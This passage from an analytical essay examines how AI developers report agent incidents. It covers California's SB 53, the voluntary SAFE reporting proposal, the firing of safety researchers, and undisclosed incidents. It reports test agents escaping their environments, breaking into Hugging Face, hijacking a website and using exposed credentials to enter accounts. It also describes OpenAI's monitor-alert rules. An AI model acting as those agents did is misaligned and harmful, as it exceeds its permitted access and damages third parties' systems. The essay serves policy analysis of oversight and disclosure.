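Other developers will notice which companies the Commission questioned. Anthropic found incidents that the victims had missed and reported them within a week. OpenAI disclosed its incident after the victim had gone public. The Commission has sent requests to both and may investigate both, while a company that found a similar incident and said nothing would have received no request. The Commission can still treat the two companies differently when it decides on penalties. If it doesn't, other developers may be safest not searching their old test records too closely.

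In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect reporting to ruin it. But its hack was already public by then, so a stricter law would mainly have exposed its competitors' unreported incidents and any future incidents of its own. The request may still have been sincere, but OpenAI risked less by making it than it would have a year earlier.

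### A voluntary scheme without protection

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), its own reporting system for AI agents (thenote.app, *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*, summarizing an Axios article). SAFE would cover unauthorized access to systems, data breaches, and agents that keep probing a target after they have reason to suspect something is wrong. Members would also document near misses and preserve evidence such as the instructions an agent received and the tools it used.

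TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, has published the proposed timetable:

- Tell the affected organization immediately.
- Tell exposed customers within 72 hours.
- Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- Publish preliminary findings within 30 days.
- Publish the status of repairs within 90 days.

Anthropic would have met some of these deadlines in July, if they run from the day a company discovers an incident. It published its findings after six days, within the 30-day limit. But it told the affected organizations only after three days, over a weekend, which is hard to call immediate. The proposal also seems to cover Anthropic's main explanation, since it states that believing an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report."

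The scheme might have helped more with OpenAI's early warnings. If OpenAI had been following SAFE in May, the team that saw agents reaching the internet would have had to document it and keep the evidence. But a record only helps if somebody reads it and acts, and in June OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite a monitoring alert.

SAFE is modeled on NASA's ASRS but lacks the parts that made pilots willing to use it. TinyFish (2026) points out that reports would go to the alliance instead of an independent body, so a developer would have to report its incidents to an organization that might include its competitors and customers. The proposal lists removing identities as a principle, but nobody had implemented this by August, when the alliance was still asking for comments.

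SAFE also offers no legal protection. Under the proposal, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights," and a voluntary alliance couldn't take those rights away in any case. A company that preserved every message its agents sent would be keeping evidence that a victim's lawyer could demand. The alliance hopes that cybersecurity's well-established habit of sharing information about threats will carry over. But that habit developed mostly around attacks by outsiders, and companies find it easier to share news of an attack they suffered than of one their own product carried out.

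### Staff who speak to outsiders

When a company can choose what it reports, outsiders depend heavily on its employees for information. SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the authorities or to certain people within the company, so it may not cover talking to an independent evaluator such as METR.

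On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job.

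Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and someone who raises a real safety concern can still mishandle confidential material. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company punished contact with one of the few outside groups that had investigated its most serious known incident.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from raising concerns. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had already made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety. They have an interest in saying this, and nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after the firings. But the fear is plausible, because Dutch air traffic controllers reported fewer incidents after prosecutors charged three of their colleagues.

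### Whether one incident could end an AI program

No leading AI program seems to have ended because of a single incident, though individual products have. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it produced convincing nonsense. Both companies kept developing language models. Cruise's robotaxi program comes closer to being canceled over one incident, but the company's handling of the accident and GM's rising costs also contributed.

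Several parties could stop an AI program, as a sponsor can. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month over privacy concerns that included a leak of users' data. California doesn't yet have the emergency shutdown power that the governor's report recommends. A court could order a company to stop using a model, although the known legal actions over the hacks are still at an early stage.

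Customers and investors could do more lasting damage by taking their money elsewhere. No public evidence so far suggests that large ones have left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the hacks. A program with several competing developers and eager buyers is in a much stronger position than SWORDS, which had three robots and one wavering customer. It is more like the Osprey, which had determined supporters in Congress, or Ukraine's ground robots, which the army can't do without.

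More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause, according to Mission Local. A developer therefore has some grounds to worry that a disaster would lead to a long shutdown. The hacks don't show whether it would, because they are not known to have injured anyone, and AI has not yet had the kind of accident that Fahey had in mind.

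Delay is a more realistic fear than cancellation. OpenAI's pause held back its most advanced work while its competitors carried on. But companies can apparently withstand a delay of several weeks. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. If so, the delay wasn't a consequence of incident reporting.

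The fear of cancellation may matter more inside a company, where the program at risk is a single training run. A team that has waited months for computing time could lose its run by reporting strange behavior, because managers can stop it. OpenAI's new rules make that threat explicit. When monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. An advantage of the rule is that the monitor raises the alert whether or not the team wants it to, but the team may still be tempted to call an alert false to avoid losing the run.

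OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI got that estimate by running the monitors on a known incident after improving them with hindsight, so they may do less well on a new one.

### Silence from the other companies

In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar, but might still have had incidents. Meta confirmed this about a month later by disclosing an incident of its own. The remaining companies may have disclosed nothing because their models stayed inside their test environments, because nobody checked, or because somebody found an incident and didn't report it. No independent record lets outsiders tell which explanation applies.

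There is a little evidence that companies have left incidents undisclosed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not made public, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few other accounts during other tests, but it did not mention the hijacking. The Reuters report shows that an incident went undisclosed, but not that OpenAI understood the incident at the time or that anyone withheld it out of fear for a program.

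The evidence about AI companies is weakest on motive. The Osprey commander said he falsified records so that the program would survive, and gene therapy researchers admitted that they worried about investors. No comparable evidence has come out of an AI company. The state investigations could produce some, since a subpoena can reach internal messages like those that revealed what Cruise's staff knew.

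California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents reported under SB 53 is unlikely to show how much companies leave out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the summary lists no incidents, the reason could be safe models, poor compliance, or a definition so narrow that even the Hugging Face hack didn't qualify.
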